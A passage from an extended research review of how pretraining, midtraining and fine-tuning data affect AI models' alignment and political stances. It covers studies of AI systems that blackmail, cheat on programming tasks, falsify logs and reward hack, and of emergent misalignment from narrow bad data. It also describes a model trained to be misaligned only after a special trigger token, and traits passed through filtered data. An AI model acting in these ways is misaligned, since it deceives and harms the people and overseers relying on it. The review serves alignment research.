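After post-training, the filter's advantage shrank to 4 points on the article questions and 5 on the textbook questions. The advantage also depended on the system prompt. On the article questions, it was 10 points with the prompt "You are an AI assistant" and 6 points with one describing the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless.

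The filter matters even less when a developer adds aligned documents. Four of the models cover every combination of using or not using the filter and adding or not adding those documents. On the article questions, the filter explains 8% of the variance among the four base models, while the documents explain 90%. After post-training, the filter's share is 0.2%, but this reflects an average of opposite effects, since the filter helped the model without added documents and slightly hurt the one with them.

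Models can also reach a low rate of misaligned choices without these documents. Olmo 3 7B, which is about the same size, chose the misaligned action in 15% of article questions under the same conditions, close to the 13% for the model trained with aligned documents. Llama 2 7B, from 2023, chose it in 44%. Those models differ from Tice and colleagues' in too many ways to identify a cause, but ordinary training choices can evidently matter as much as a special set of documents.

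### When misaligned examples make a model safer

The model trained with misaligned documents had the highest rate of bad behaviour before post-training, but a lower rate than both the unfiltered and filtered models afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to suppress in post-training, as the Harvard team found with text from 4chan.

The timing of the exposure seems to matter. The researchers also added the documents only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it. These are the rates on article questions:

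| When documents were added | Misaligned: base | Misaligned: post-trained | Aligned: base | Aligned: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 51% | 27% | 9% | 13% |
| Midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 6% | 24% |
| After midtraining | 74% | 46% | 1% | 15% |

Adding documents about misaligned AI late in training made the post-trained model about 10 points worse than the unfiltered model, while adding such documents throughout training made it 8 points better. The December 2025 draft of *Alignment Pretraining*, in which the documents appeared only in midtraining, had reported only the harmful result, with 60% for the model trained on them and 46% for the unfiltered model.

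The reversal is still odd. The misalignment rate of the model trained on misaligned documents throughout fell substantially during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the proportion of these documents in its training data had not changed. Tice and colleagues have no explanation for this. It could be a real effect of early exposure or a quirk of one training run.

### Personality, further training and narrow harmful data

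The researchers also gave the models TRAIT, a personality test with about 8,000 multiple-choice questions. One question is whether it is acceptable to destroy a rival's business as payback, with answers ranging from a frank conversation to hacking. Before post-training, the aligned documents lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy. They hardly changed the "Big Five" traits, such as agreeableness and openness, so their effect on character seems fairly narrow.

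On this test, the filtered base model scored higher than the unfiltered one for negative traits, even though it chose fewer misaligned actions in the main test. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had not learned well how an AI system behaves, so its answers were closer to random. The same filter can therefore make a model look better or worse depending on which character test a researcher picks. Post-training removed most of these differences.

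To test whether the effects would last, the researchers trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Misalignment rates stayed roughly at their post-training levels. In the December draft, the unfiltered model and the one with misaligned documents had seemed to return to their base rates after a smaller amount of such training. When the larger test failed to reproduce this, the researchers added a note to the draft saying they had been "mostly reading tea leaves".

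The aligned documents also did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model misbehave more generally. All four main models became misaligned after training on harmful advice about medicine, money or sport, and no version of the pretraining text protected consistently better than the others.

### One blocklist among many

Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents, of which 230 showed AI systems or other intelligent non-humans in conflict with people. They designed the blocklist to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data. This is a sensible way to remove nearly all negative portrayals of AI, but it also removes a lot of other text. The terms that most often triggered the filter included "machine learning", "neural networks" and "transformers". The filter removed a news report on a public discussion of military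 ethics, and a podcast that was mostly an advert for a course on making professional contacts.

A developer worried about self-fulfilling misalignment could defend several other filters:

- removing only pages on which an AI behaves badly, and keeping neutral ones
- removing fiction but keeping research on AI risk
- using a trained classifier instead of keywords
- removing the relevant sentences and keeping the rest of the page
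- removing the text only from midtraining

Each would teach the model something different about what an AI system is. The 14-point fall therefore shows the effect of training a model on very little text about AI of any kind, but not how much of the fall comes from losing stories about bad AI systems. Tice and colleagues consider the blocklist too crude for a commercial model and recommend adding good examples instead.

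The researchers trained each version only once because a full run took about 20,000 hours of computing and cost around $35,000. Two more seeds for each of the four main models would have cost about $280,000. The paper's error bars cover only variation across the eight question formats, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs. The researchers cite evidence that training is stable across seeds, including PolyPythias, but the models in that study were much smaller and included two clear outliers.

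Chang and colleagues measured refusal rates and found that the gap between two runs had a standard deviation of about 5 points. If misalignment rates vary as much, chance could easily produce the 6-point rise from misaligned documents or the filter's 4-point advantage after post-training. Chance is much less likely to produce the filter's 14-point advantage before post-training, and could hardly produce the 36-point fall from aligned documents.

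Another worry is that the unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to favour an option because of its position. Since every question appears in both orders, a model that always picks the first option has a misalignment rate of 50%. If a share $\beta$ of answers depends only on position and the true rate is $m$, the test gives

$$\frac{\beta}{2} + (1-\beta)\,m$$

To turn a true rate of 31% into 45%, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.74, which means the model would pick the first option about 87% of the time. For most formats, the base models picked it between 40% and 60% of the time. The position of the options can therefore explain only a small part of the filter's effect.

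### OpenAI's test with a reasoning model

A more serious problem is that the added documents resemble the test. Readers of the December draft suspected that the documents worked mainly because they described the same situations as the questions. Tice and colleagues accept that this may be the main reason their documents did so much better than two collections of stories about kind and trustworthy AI characters. The fall on textbook questions is evidence against an effect limited to those situations, but the textbook questions have the same format, and the same model wrote them.

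In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested this under more demanding conditions. The researchers started with an ordinary pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents from *Alignment Pretraining* and another on the same number of tokens of the misaligned ones. A third copy skipped this step. All three then learned to reason through mathematics, code and other questions with checkable answers, and scored similarly on tests of ability.

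On the original forced-choice questions, the copies ranked as expected, with the one trained on aligned documents doing best and the one trained on misaligned documents doing worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three copies also behaved much better overall.

The order did not hold on seven tests in which the model writes its own answers, including tests of deception in realistic ChatGPT conversations, compliance with OpenAI's published rules, and blackmail. The two copies with added documents scored about the same on five of them. The copy with aligned documents did better on the blackmail test, and the one with misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On every test, both did at least as well as the copy with no added documents.

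OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment may make the topic more prominent to the model, whether the AI in the text behaves well or badly. If so, a filter could do harm even when it removes only examples of AI behaving badly. The study did not test this.

In the last group of tests, the models had to carry out tasks, including programming problems that they could pass only by cheating. The three copies' average results did not differ significantly. The copy trained on the aligned documents did best on two of the tests, including one about falsifying logs, and worst on one about checking long documents. Further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents did.

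### What each study can claim

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini |
| Added documents | 5.5 billion tokens, or about 500 million in the late versions | 340 million tokens |
| When added | Throughout training, or late | Between pretraining and post-training |
| Other text mixed in | Yes | No |
| Model with AI text removed | Yes | No |
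| Post-training | Conversations and preference pairs, including safety examples | Reasoning, with no safety examples |
| Tests of disposition | Forced choice | Forced choice, chat and agent tasks |

The two studies agree where they overlap. Both found that the documents changed answers to the original questions, and that the change was smaller after post-training. They disagree only about how much this matters, because Tice and colleagues had no chat or agent tests that could have shown the effect fading. Their models were too weak for realistic agent tasks.

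*Alignment Pretraining* provides evidence that text about AI can change the choices of a fairly small model, and that some of the change survives ordinary post-training. OpenAI found that one set of documents, added late and in a modest amount, did not reliably improve the behaviour of a stronger reasoning model. The smaller amount of text, the late start, the reinforcement learning or another difference could explain the weaker result, but the studies differ in all of these at once, so we can't tell which was responsible.

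OpenAI left out safety training to keep the effect of the documents visible. A commercial model would have such training, which could strengthen the effect or outweigh it. The study also doesn't show whether developers should filter out web text about AI, because all three copies were trained on it.

### Values from the first token

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added comments in the future assistant's voice to the web text, a more direct approach than describing well-behaved AI systems. Another model read part of a page and wrote a first-person comment on it, following a written set of values. The comments averaged 53 tokens and appeared in about a tenth of pages. By volume, half of those pages were harmful and half were harmless.

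The four models each had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One learned from comments throughout training and another only during midtraining. The third and fourth had no comments, and the fourth also did not learn from pages that a classifier had scored as harmful. All four had the same post-training, on data written in the same voice as the comments.

On moral dilemmas that the training did not cover, the model trained with comments from the start chose the risky action about 18 percentage points less often than the model trained without comments. In one dilemma, an AI finds that a trial of a life-saving drug used invented results, and must either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. Adding comments only in midtraining did not produce this improvement, nor did removing harmful pages. The model trained with comments from the start ranked truthfulness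 and justice highest among its values, while the other three still favoured learning and creativity.

This is clearer evidence about timing than *Alignment Pretraining* provides, because Minder and colleagues trained both models on the same comments and the same total text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the model trained on aligned documents throughout was given about ten times as many of them as the late versions were. Early comments were not better for everything, though, since midtraining alone was enough to make the model resist jailbreaks.

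The result is also a reason not to rely on small experiments. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, early comments reduced risky choices by only about 2 points. A developer who started with that trial might have dropped the idea. Dispositions may be harder to predict from small models than the abilities that Magnusson and colleagues tested. But Minder and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at each size, so part of the growth in the effect could be chance.

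The advantage on the dilemmas depended on post-training that fit the pretraining text. It mostly did not appear when the researchers used the original answers from public datasets instead of answers in the assistant's voice. They also removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the value document. The model with early comments still cited that article 21% as often as it otherwise would, while the model without comments never did. Some of what the model had learned in pretraining therefore persisted without post-training examples of it.

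Further training on chemistry weakened the values of all the models, but those with early comments kept their lead. Resistance to jailbreaks was more fragile. The success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early comments gave no clear protection. Adding safety examples equal to 5% of the chemistry data restored the resistance. Nobody has yet shown whether these values would survive extensive reinforcement learning.

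### What later training can undo

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for the point at which adding documents stops working. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by picking the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text.

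The model was then trained on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in a new case, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A model trained first on text about profit-seeking clerks, and then on the same examples, picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand.

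Next, Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases in which the clerk chose profit over the charter. The share of the model's decisions that followed the charter fell from 90% to 13%. In conversation, the model still described the charter correctly and endorsed it about as often as before, so an opinion questionnaire would not have detected the change.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. With another model, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points after training on example decisions, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it often used ideas from the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew.

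This may help explain why the other studies' results differ. The safety examples that Tice and colleagues used in post-training mostly concern misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and rarely power-seeking or deception by an AI, so little in their post-training competed with the aligned documents. By contrast, reinforcement learning on difficult tasks, as in OpenAI's study, gives a model many chances to learn new behaviors. The explanation is tentative because Baines and colleagues mostly used one seed per condition and an artificial task.

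At least one test with reinforcement learning has had a positive result. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) describes how Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tried to correct the behaviour behind the blackmail by training models on documents about the company's constitution for Claude. According to Baines and colleagues, this improved behaviour in agent tests unlike the training data, and the improvement could last through later reinforcement learning. These documents explain values, whereas OpenAI's study used stories about particular dilemmas, so the kind of document may matter as well as the training stage.

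### Reasons to keep text about AI

A filter that removes discussion of AI also removes most of what people have written about which AI behaviour is bad and why. Some readers of the December draft thought this could backfire. A model that has never read about reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored) might try it less often at first. But if the model discovers reward hacking during reinforcement learning, it would have less basis for recognising it as a mistake, and training might teach it worse lessons. None of the experiments with filtered text has tested this, because Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning.

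A filtered model would also know less about AI risk, which would make it less useful for safety research or policy advice. A more basic objection is that a capable system might seek power because power helps with almost any goal, whether or not it has read about machines that do so. If so, changing the training text would remove early signs of misalignment in weak models and leave the main danger in place. The forced-choice results can't settle this, because the models tested aren't capable of carrying out plans to gain power.

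Geodesic Research, the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, has moved on from filtering and from full pretraining runs. In 2026 it called alignment pretraining "not a one-size-fits-all solution" and turned to midtraining, which lets it work with larger models and is easier for AI companies to adopt. The group now studies whether midtraining can prepare a model to stay aligned through reinforcement learning. Young, one of its researchers, describes an experiment that kept accounts of misaligned AI in the training text of a 120-billion-parameter model. The documents described AI systems as misaligned in a special mode, marked by a new token, and aligned outside it. The model learned to confine misalignment largely to that mode.

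## Political opinions in corpora cleaned in different ways

Few pipelines contain a rule about politics, but a filter that selects encyclopedias over forums, or drops pages with swearing, could still remove more text from one political side than the other. The best evidence that this makes little difference is from 2025. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues) compared four pretraining corpora from three developers and found similar political leanings in all four and in most of the models trained on them.

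### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents

Ceron and colleagues chose Olmo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B, three open models whose training data overlap as little as possible. They randomly sampled the models' pretraining and midtraining text, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text, and sampled two of Olmo 3's post-training datasets in much the same way. Each sample had between 145,000 and 474,000 documents.

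Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and Gemma's label took precedence when the two disagreed. The neutral label covers both centrist text and text unrelated to politics.

| Dataset | Used to train | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
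| RefinedWeb | Falcon2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example conversations | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, and the imbalance is largest in the post-training data. The classifier probably understates it, since on news articles that people had labelled, it found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. On blogs and other web documents, it found 89% of the right-leaning ones and 81% of the left-leaning ones.

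The classifier's false-alarm rate on web documents is harder to judge, because the test on them included no neutral ones. It labeled 14% of neutral news articles left-leaning or right-leaning. The rate must be lower on ordinary web pages, since only 6% of all documents in Dolma 3 received a political label. But even a rate of 1% would account for about one in six of those labels.

As a check, Ceron and colleagues identified the news outlets that the political documents came from. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.34% of RefinedWeb and right-leaning ones 0.22%. This supports the direction of the imbalance but not its size, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list counted as left-leaning.

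### Similar stances on eight issues

A document's general leaning says little about its position on a particular policy. The researchers therefore had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge whether documents supported or opposed eight policies, including more social welfare, stricter migration rules and free-market economics. If $s$ documents support a policy and $o$ oppose it, the corpus has a stance of

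$$S = \frac{s - o}{s + o}$$

which runs from −1 (all opposed) to 1 (all in favour).

The test of the models' own stances used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week. Each model answered every statement 2,160 times, with 30 repetitions for each combination of six wordings and 12 sets of instructions.

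All six datasets leaned the same way on every issue. The stances of the four pretraining corpora correlated with one another at 0.96 on average. The models mostly favoured welfare, environmental protection, a liberal society and an open foreign policy, and opposed free-market economics. Across the eight issues, the correlation between a model's stances and those of its training data averaged 0.88. Pythia had the lowest correlation, 0.66, which was not statistically significant. Many of Pythia's answers were unusable.

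Developers cleaned these corpora in very different ways. RefinedWeb's developers used no quality classifier, for example, while the Olmo 3 team relied on one. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation has only a limited effect on a corpus's overall politics. If they are right, developers can clean the same web data by different rules and still produce models of similar political character.

A little arithmetic shows why the direction is so stable. Suppose a filter keeps a share $k_L$ of left-leaning documents and $k_R$ of right-leaning ones. The ratio between them then changes from $R$ to

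$$R' = R \times \frac{k_L}{k_R}$$

A filter would have to keep right-leaning pages at more than 2.27 times the rate of left-leaning ones to reverse a left-to-right ratio of 2.27. A filter that ignores politics is unlikely to be that selective. But it seems quite possible that such a filter would keep left-leaning pages at 78% of the rate of right-leaning ones, which is enough to get from RefinedWeb's ratio to Dolma 3's. Filters could also change which side is more common on issues where the two are nearly equal. In these corpora that issue is law and order, on which most of the datasets and models showed only weak stances.

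### What the correlations can hide

A correlation ignores how strong the stances are. Suppose one corpus has stances of 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2 on three issues, and another has 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1. Their correlation is 1, although the second corpus leans half as far. On the first issue, 80% of the relevant documents in the first corpus are supportive, compared with 65% in the second. If models answer in proportion to their training texts, as in the formula from Mohri and colleagues, their shares of supportive answers on that issue would differ by 15 percentage points.

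RefinedWeb and the Pile differed significantly from Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 on foreign policy and free-market economics. On economics, the stance was roughly twice as strong in one pair as in the other. The Pile also differed from Dolma 3 on welfare and liberal social values. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that curation seems to change the strength of stances on some issues but not their direction.

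The same classifier labelled every corpus, which may make the corpora look more alike than they are. For instance, if it tends to label ambiguous text as favouring environmental protection, it will shift the results for every corpus in that direction.

The figure of 0.88 is also weaker evidence than it seems that a model takes its politics from its own training data. Take a model whose correlation with its own corpus is 0.88, and a second corpus whose correlation with the first is 0.96. The model's correlation with the second corpus must then lie in the range

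$$0.88 \times 0.96 \pm \sqrt{(1-0.88^2)(1-0.96^2)} \approx 0.84 \pm 0.13$$

The correlation is at least 0.71 even though the model never trained on that corpus. Each correlation also covers only eight issues, and for Falcon2 the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98.

More fundamentally, nobody retrained a model for this study. The three model families differ in size, design and text sources as well as in filtering, and two of the four pretraining corpora belong to the same model. Any of these other differences could hide a filter's effect or be mistaken for one.

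The DataDecide models would allow a better test, because several of their data recipes differ only in the quality classifier or its threshold. Models this small may answer political questions erratically, so researchers would probably have to compare the probabilities the models assign to "agree" and "disagree".

### Training on partisan news and forums

An older experiment did change the training text while holding the model fixed. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text, three from news outlets (left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning) and three from Reddit (left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political). They first removed text that a classifier judged hateful, so a toxicity filter would keep most of the partisan text that remained.

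They tested the models with the political compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives an economic and a social score between −10 and 10. After training on left-leaning Reddit posts, RoBERTa's social score moved from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03, on the liberal side. This change was unusually large, since RoBERTa's social score moved by an average of 1.60 points after training on Reddit and 0.64 after training on news. Training for longer or on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

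Small shifts can still affect how a model performs a task. Feng and colleagues trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. The left-leaning and right-leaning Reddit versions differed by only 0.4 points in overall accuracy on one dataset, but the left-leaning one was better at spotting hatred of Black people (89.8 against 88.0) and the right-leaning one hatred of white people (86.9 against 85.1).

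The questionnaire is a crude measure. Feng and colleagues note that it focuses on Western debates and that critics have faulted it for vague statements, unclear scoring and a libertarian bias.

Feng and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Ceron and colleagues because the changes to the training text differed so much in size. About 38 of every 1,000 documents in Dolma 3 lean left and 22 lean right, compared with 31 and 14 in RefinedWeb. Switching between them changes the political mixture slightly, and most of the text in either has nothing to do with politics. In the last stage of training, Feng and colleagues gave their models text chosen for its political leaning. Their experiment shows that political text can shift a model's political leaning, but it doesn't show how far a filter's small, accidental change in the mixture would shift it.

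### State media in Chinese web text

A more recent experiment has better controls. In *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a model that had seen little Chinese, on three kinds of Chinese text:

- newspaper articles that follow a script from the government
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date
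- random pages from CulturaX, a cleaned and deduplicated web corpus

All the models then had the same standard post-training in English and answered 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, a model gave answers more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a smaller effect in the same direction. Because of the matching, a difference in subject matter can't easily explain why the scripted articles had the larger effect.

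However, the 80% is the share of answers that became more favourable and doesn't measure how much they changed. The scripted articles were also concentrated at the end of pretraining, whereas in an ordinary corpus they would be scattered among billions of other pages.

Waight and colleagues also searched CulturaX for text that overlapped heavily with scripted articles or articles from a state-backed news app. They found such text in 1.64% of the Chinese pages, about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

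This text is hard to filter out. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the pages in the corpus. Deduplication had not removed these pages either, perhaps because many copy only part of an article.

Ceron and colleagues studied only English text, so the agreement they found between corpora may not extend to other languages. The choice of sources could matter much more where a government controls much of what people publish. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that pretraining corpora contain state media from many more countries, in 114 languages.

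### A filter aimed at political text

At least one developer has deliberately filtered its training data on political grounds. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages from the Latvian company Tilde. The developers blocked websites known for Russian propaganda, some of which EU law bans. They then sorted the remaining Russian text into 200 topics and removed the topics with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, which made up about 5% of Russian documents.

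They reason that Russian law punishes dissent on these subjects, so the Russian-language web mostly carries the state's view, while text in the other languages contains a range of opinions. The argument is defensible, but filtering by topic also removes text by Russian speakers who disagree with their government. A developer with the same aim could have kept the topics and removed only text that resembles known propaganda.

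The filter's effect on the model's political opinions is unknown. Bergmanis and colleagues could not afford to train a second model without the filter, and they did not test for political bias, partly because no suitable test exists in most of the model's languages. If the removed documents were of average length, they contained around 4 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the amount the model trained on. They may still have been a large part of the Russian text about the war in Ukraine that the model would otherwise have trained on.

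### How much of a model's politics comes from pretraining

Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's stances already matched its training data before post-training, with a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion about attitudes to countries. They asked seven open models, before and after post-training, which of two countries had acted more justifiably in disputes such as one in which a country shoots down another's military aircraft.

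They describe six of the seven base models as close to neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most in post-training and was the only model to end up clearly in favour of China. Its log-odds of choosing China's side rose from −0.15 to 2.91, equivalent to a rise from 46% to 95% of the time. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction one might expect from its developer's home country or region, though with so few families this could be chance.

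The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A base model's stances can be weak and still correlate highly with those in its training data, and post-training can then make some of them much stronger. All six of the "neutral" base models leaned slightly against China, as one might expect if they had learned from similar web text. Bladon and Bent also accept that base models may have preferences that a forced-choice test doesn't detect.

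Post-training does not necessarily erase what a model learned earlier, since the effect of the scripted Chinese articles remained after post-training in English.

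## Filtering fine-tuning data

Post-training datasets are small, so a single cleaning rule can change much of what a model learns from them. Tulu 3, a popular open collection of example conversations, has 939,343 examples. Researchers who filter such collections for safety often remove a fifth of the examples, but very few look harmful, so choosing which ones to remove is hard.

### When a model's values change

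Some traits take a recognisable form inside a model very early in pretraining. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as malice or flattery. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 for finished assistants, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted it to base models. They took 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B. At each one, they had the model write about a character with the trait and about one with the opposite trait, and subtracted the average activations:

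$$v = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}$$

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The vector for "evil" was about as effective after 12 billion tokens as it ever became, but the humour vector barely worked even at the end. Vectors from these early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant. Results were similar for a second model, Apertus 8B.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates these personas and post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses them. If so, a pretraining filter would have to be extremely thorough to keep a model from learning what malice is. But steering shows only that a model can represent a trait, so a filter could still affect how often the trait appears unprompted.

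Other work attributes more influence to the first stage of post-training. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on one of two common datasets, WildChat or Alpaca, and tracked their answers to 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. WildChat consists of real conversations with a chatbot, and 72% of its relevant examples are neutral. Alpaca consists of instructions and answers written by a model, and 67% of its relevant examples are supportive.

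The models took on these stances quickly. On immigration, fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised it by 1 point and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. Developers usually choose between these datasets for their effect on instruction-following, so their effect on opinions is arbitrary in the sense used here.

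Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on standard preference pairs and report "minimal to no" change in values. This understates their results, because one algorithm raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. Most changes were smaller, though, plausibly because, as they suggest, the better and worse answers in these pairs differ mainly in style. When they built pairs whose answers took opposite sides, DPO strongly reinforced a stance the model already favoured and moved the model partway towards a stance it did not favour.

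Olmo 3 7B followed a different pattern when tested on 43,960 questions, each an implicit choice between two of 265 values. Its answers changed substantially during both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, but very little during reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning made the model more cautious, and preference training partly reversed this. Much of the change may be due to changes in how readily the model refuses, because refusals count as strong support for many of the cautious values.

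Preference training looks better on the measure Moskvoretskii and colleagues used. In the same family of models, it reduced the effect of steering towards malice and flattery more than any other training stage. A model can become harder to steer towards malice and also more willing to comply with risky requests, so how good the same preference data looks depends on the test.

### Narrow data with broad effects

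In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, the first reported case of emergent misalignment. A toxicity filter would pass this data because insecure code contains no insults or threats. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the data asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, so a filter that checks only the answers could not separate the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

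Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly. Training on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and it is also harder to filter out.

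Wang and colleagues tested how clean a dataset has to be by mixing correct and incorrect answers in datasets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% was wrong. An internal feature they associate with a "toxic persona" became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. A model tested after filtering could therefore get a perfect score even though the remaining bad examples have begun to change it.

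Fine-tuning on only about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment that insecure code had caused, and fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well.

The thresholds are uncertain. For *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) also trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples. They varied the share of correct examples from 10% to 90% and ran three seeds for each mixture. In their graphs, moral alignment declines noticeably only when more than 75% of the finance, health or legal advice is wrong, and flawed code has no effect at any share. Yet in their conclusion they warn of a dramatic loss of safety when only 10% of the data is wrong. The graphs are better evidence than the warning, but they show different results from those of Wang and colleagues for both health advice and code.

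Differences in scoring could explain some of this. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that misalignment rates depend on the judge and its threshold, as well as on the model and training setup, and that a model damaged by fine-tuning can be hard to tell from a misaligned one. A single rate also doesn't show how models are misaligned. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice.

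All of these datasets are also artificial. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary text written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with.

### Traits that pass through a filter

A filter can remove every visible sign of a trait and still fail to stop it from spreading. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the usual experiment:

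1. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. The teacher writes thousands of sequences of numbers.
3. A filter discards any answer that refers to the trait. In some versions, it discards everything except three-digit numbers and the marks between them.
4. Researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is. It names cats more often than before.

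Cloud and colleagues explain this by the fact that teacher and student start from the same weights. Their argument can be simplified as follows. Let $d$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ describe how the model's output changes when its weights change. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $Jd$. If the student takes a training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}Jd$. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

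$$d \cdot (\eta J^{\top} J d) = \eta\,\lVert Jd \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves towards it, whatever the text is about. If the student starts from different weights, its $J$ differs from the teacher's and the guarantee no longer holds.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that shared weights help a great deal but are not necessary. The study fine-tuned many students under different settings and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. For the Pythia models, "different data" means the same corpus in another order, while for the OLMo models, which come from DataDecide,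 it means another corpus.

| Teacher and student | Pythia: above all controls | Pythia: median gain | OLMo: above all controls | OLMo: median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Same starting weights, different data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different starting weights, same data | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

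The gain is the rise in the probability of naming the animal. The median covers only the students that beat every control, so the typical gain across all students is smaller. Even in the last row, far more students beat the controls than would by chance, but the effect is much weaker than between copies of one model. In the OLMo results, changing only the corpus cut the median gain from 9.6 points to 2.1, which suggests that a pretraining filter can affect what a model later absorbs from another model's text.

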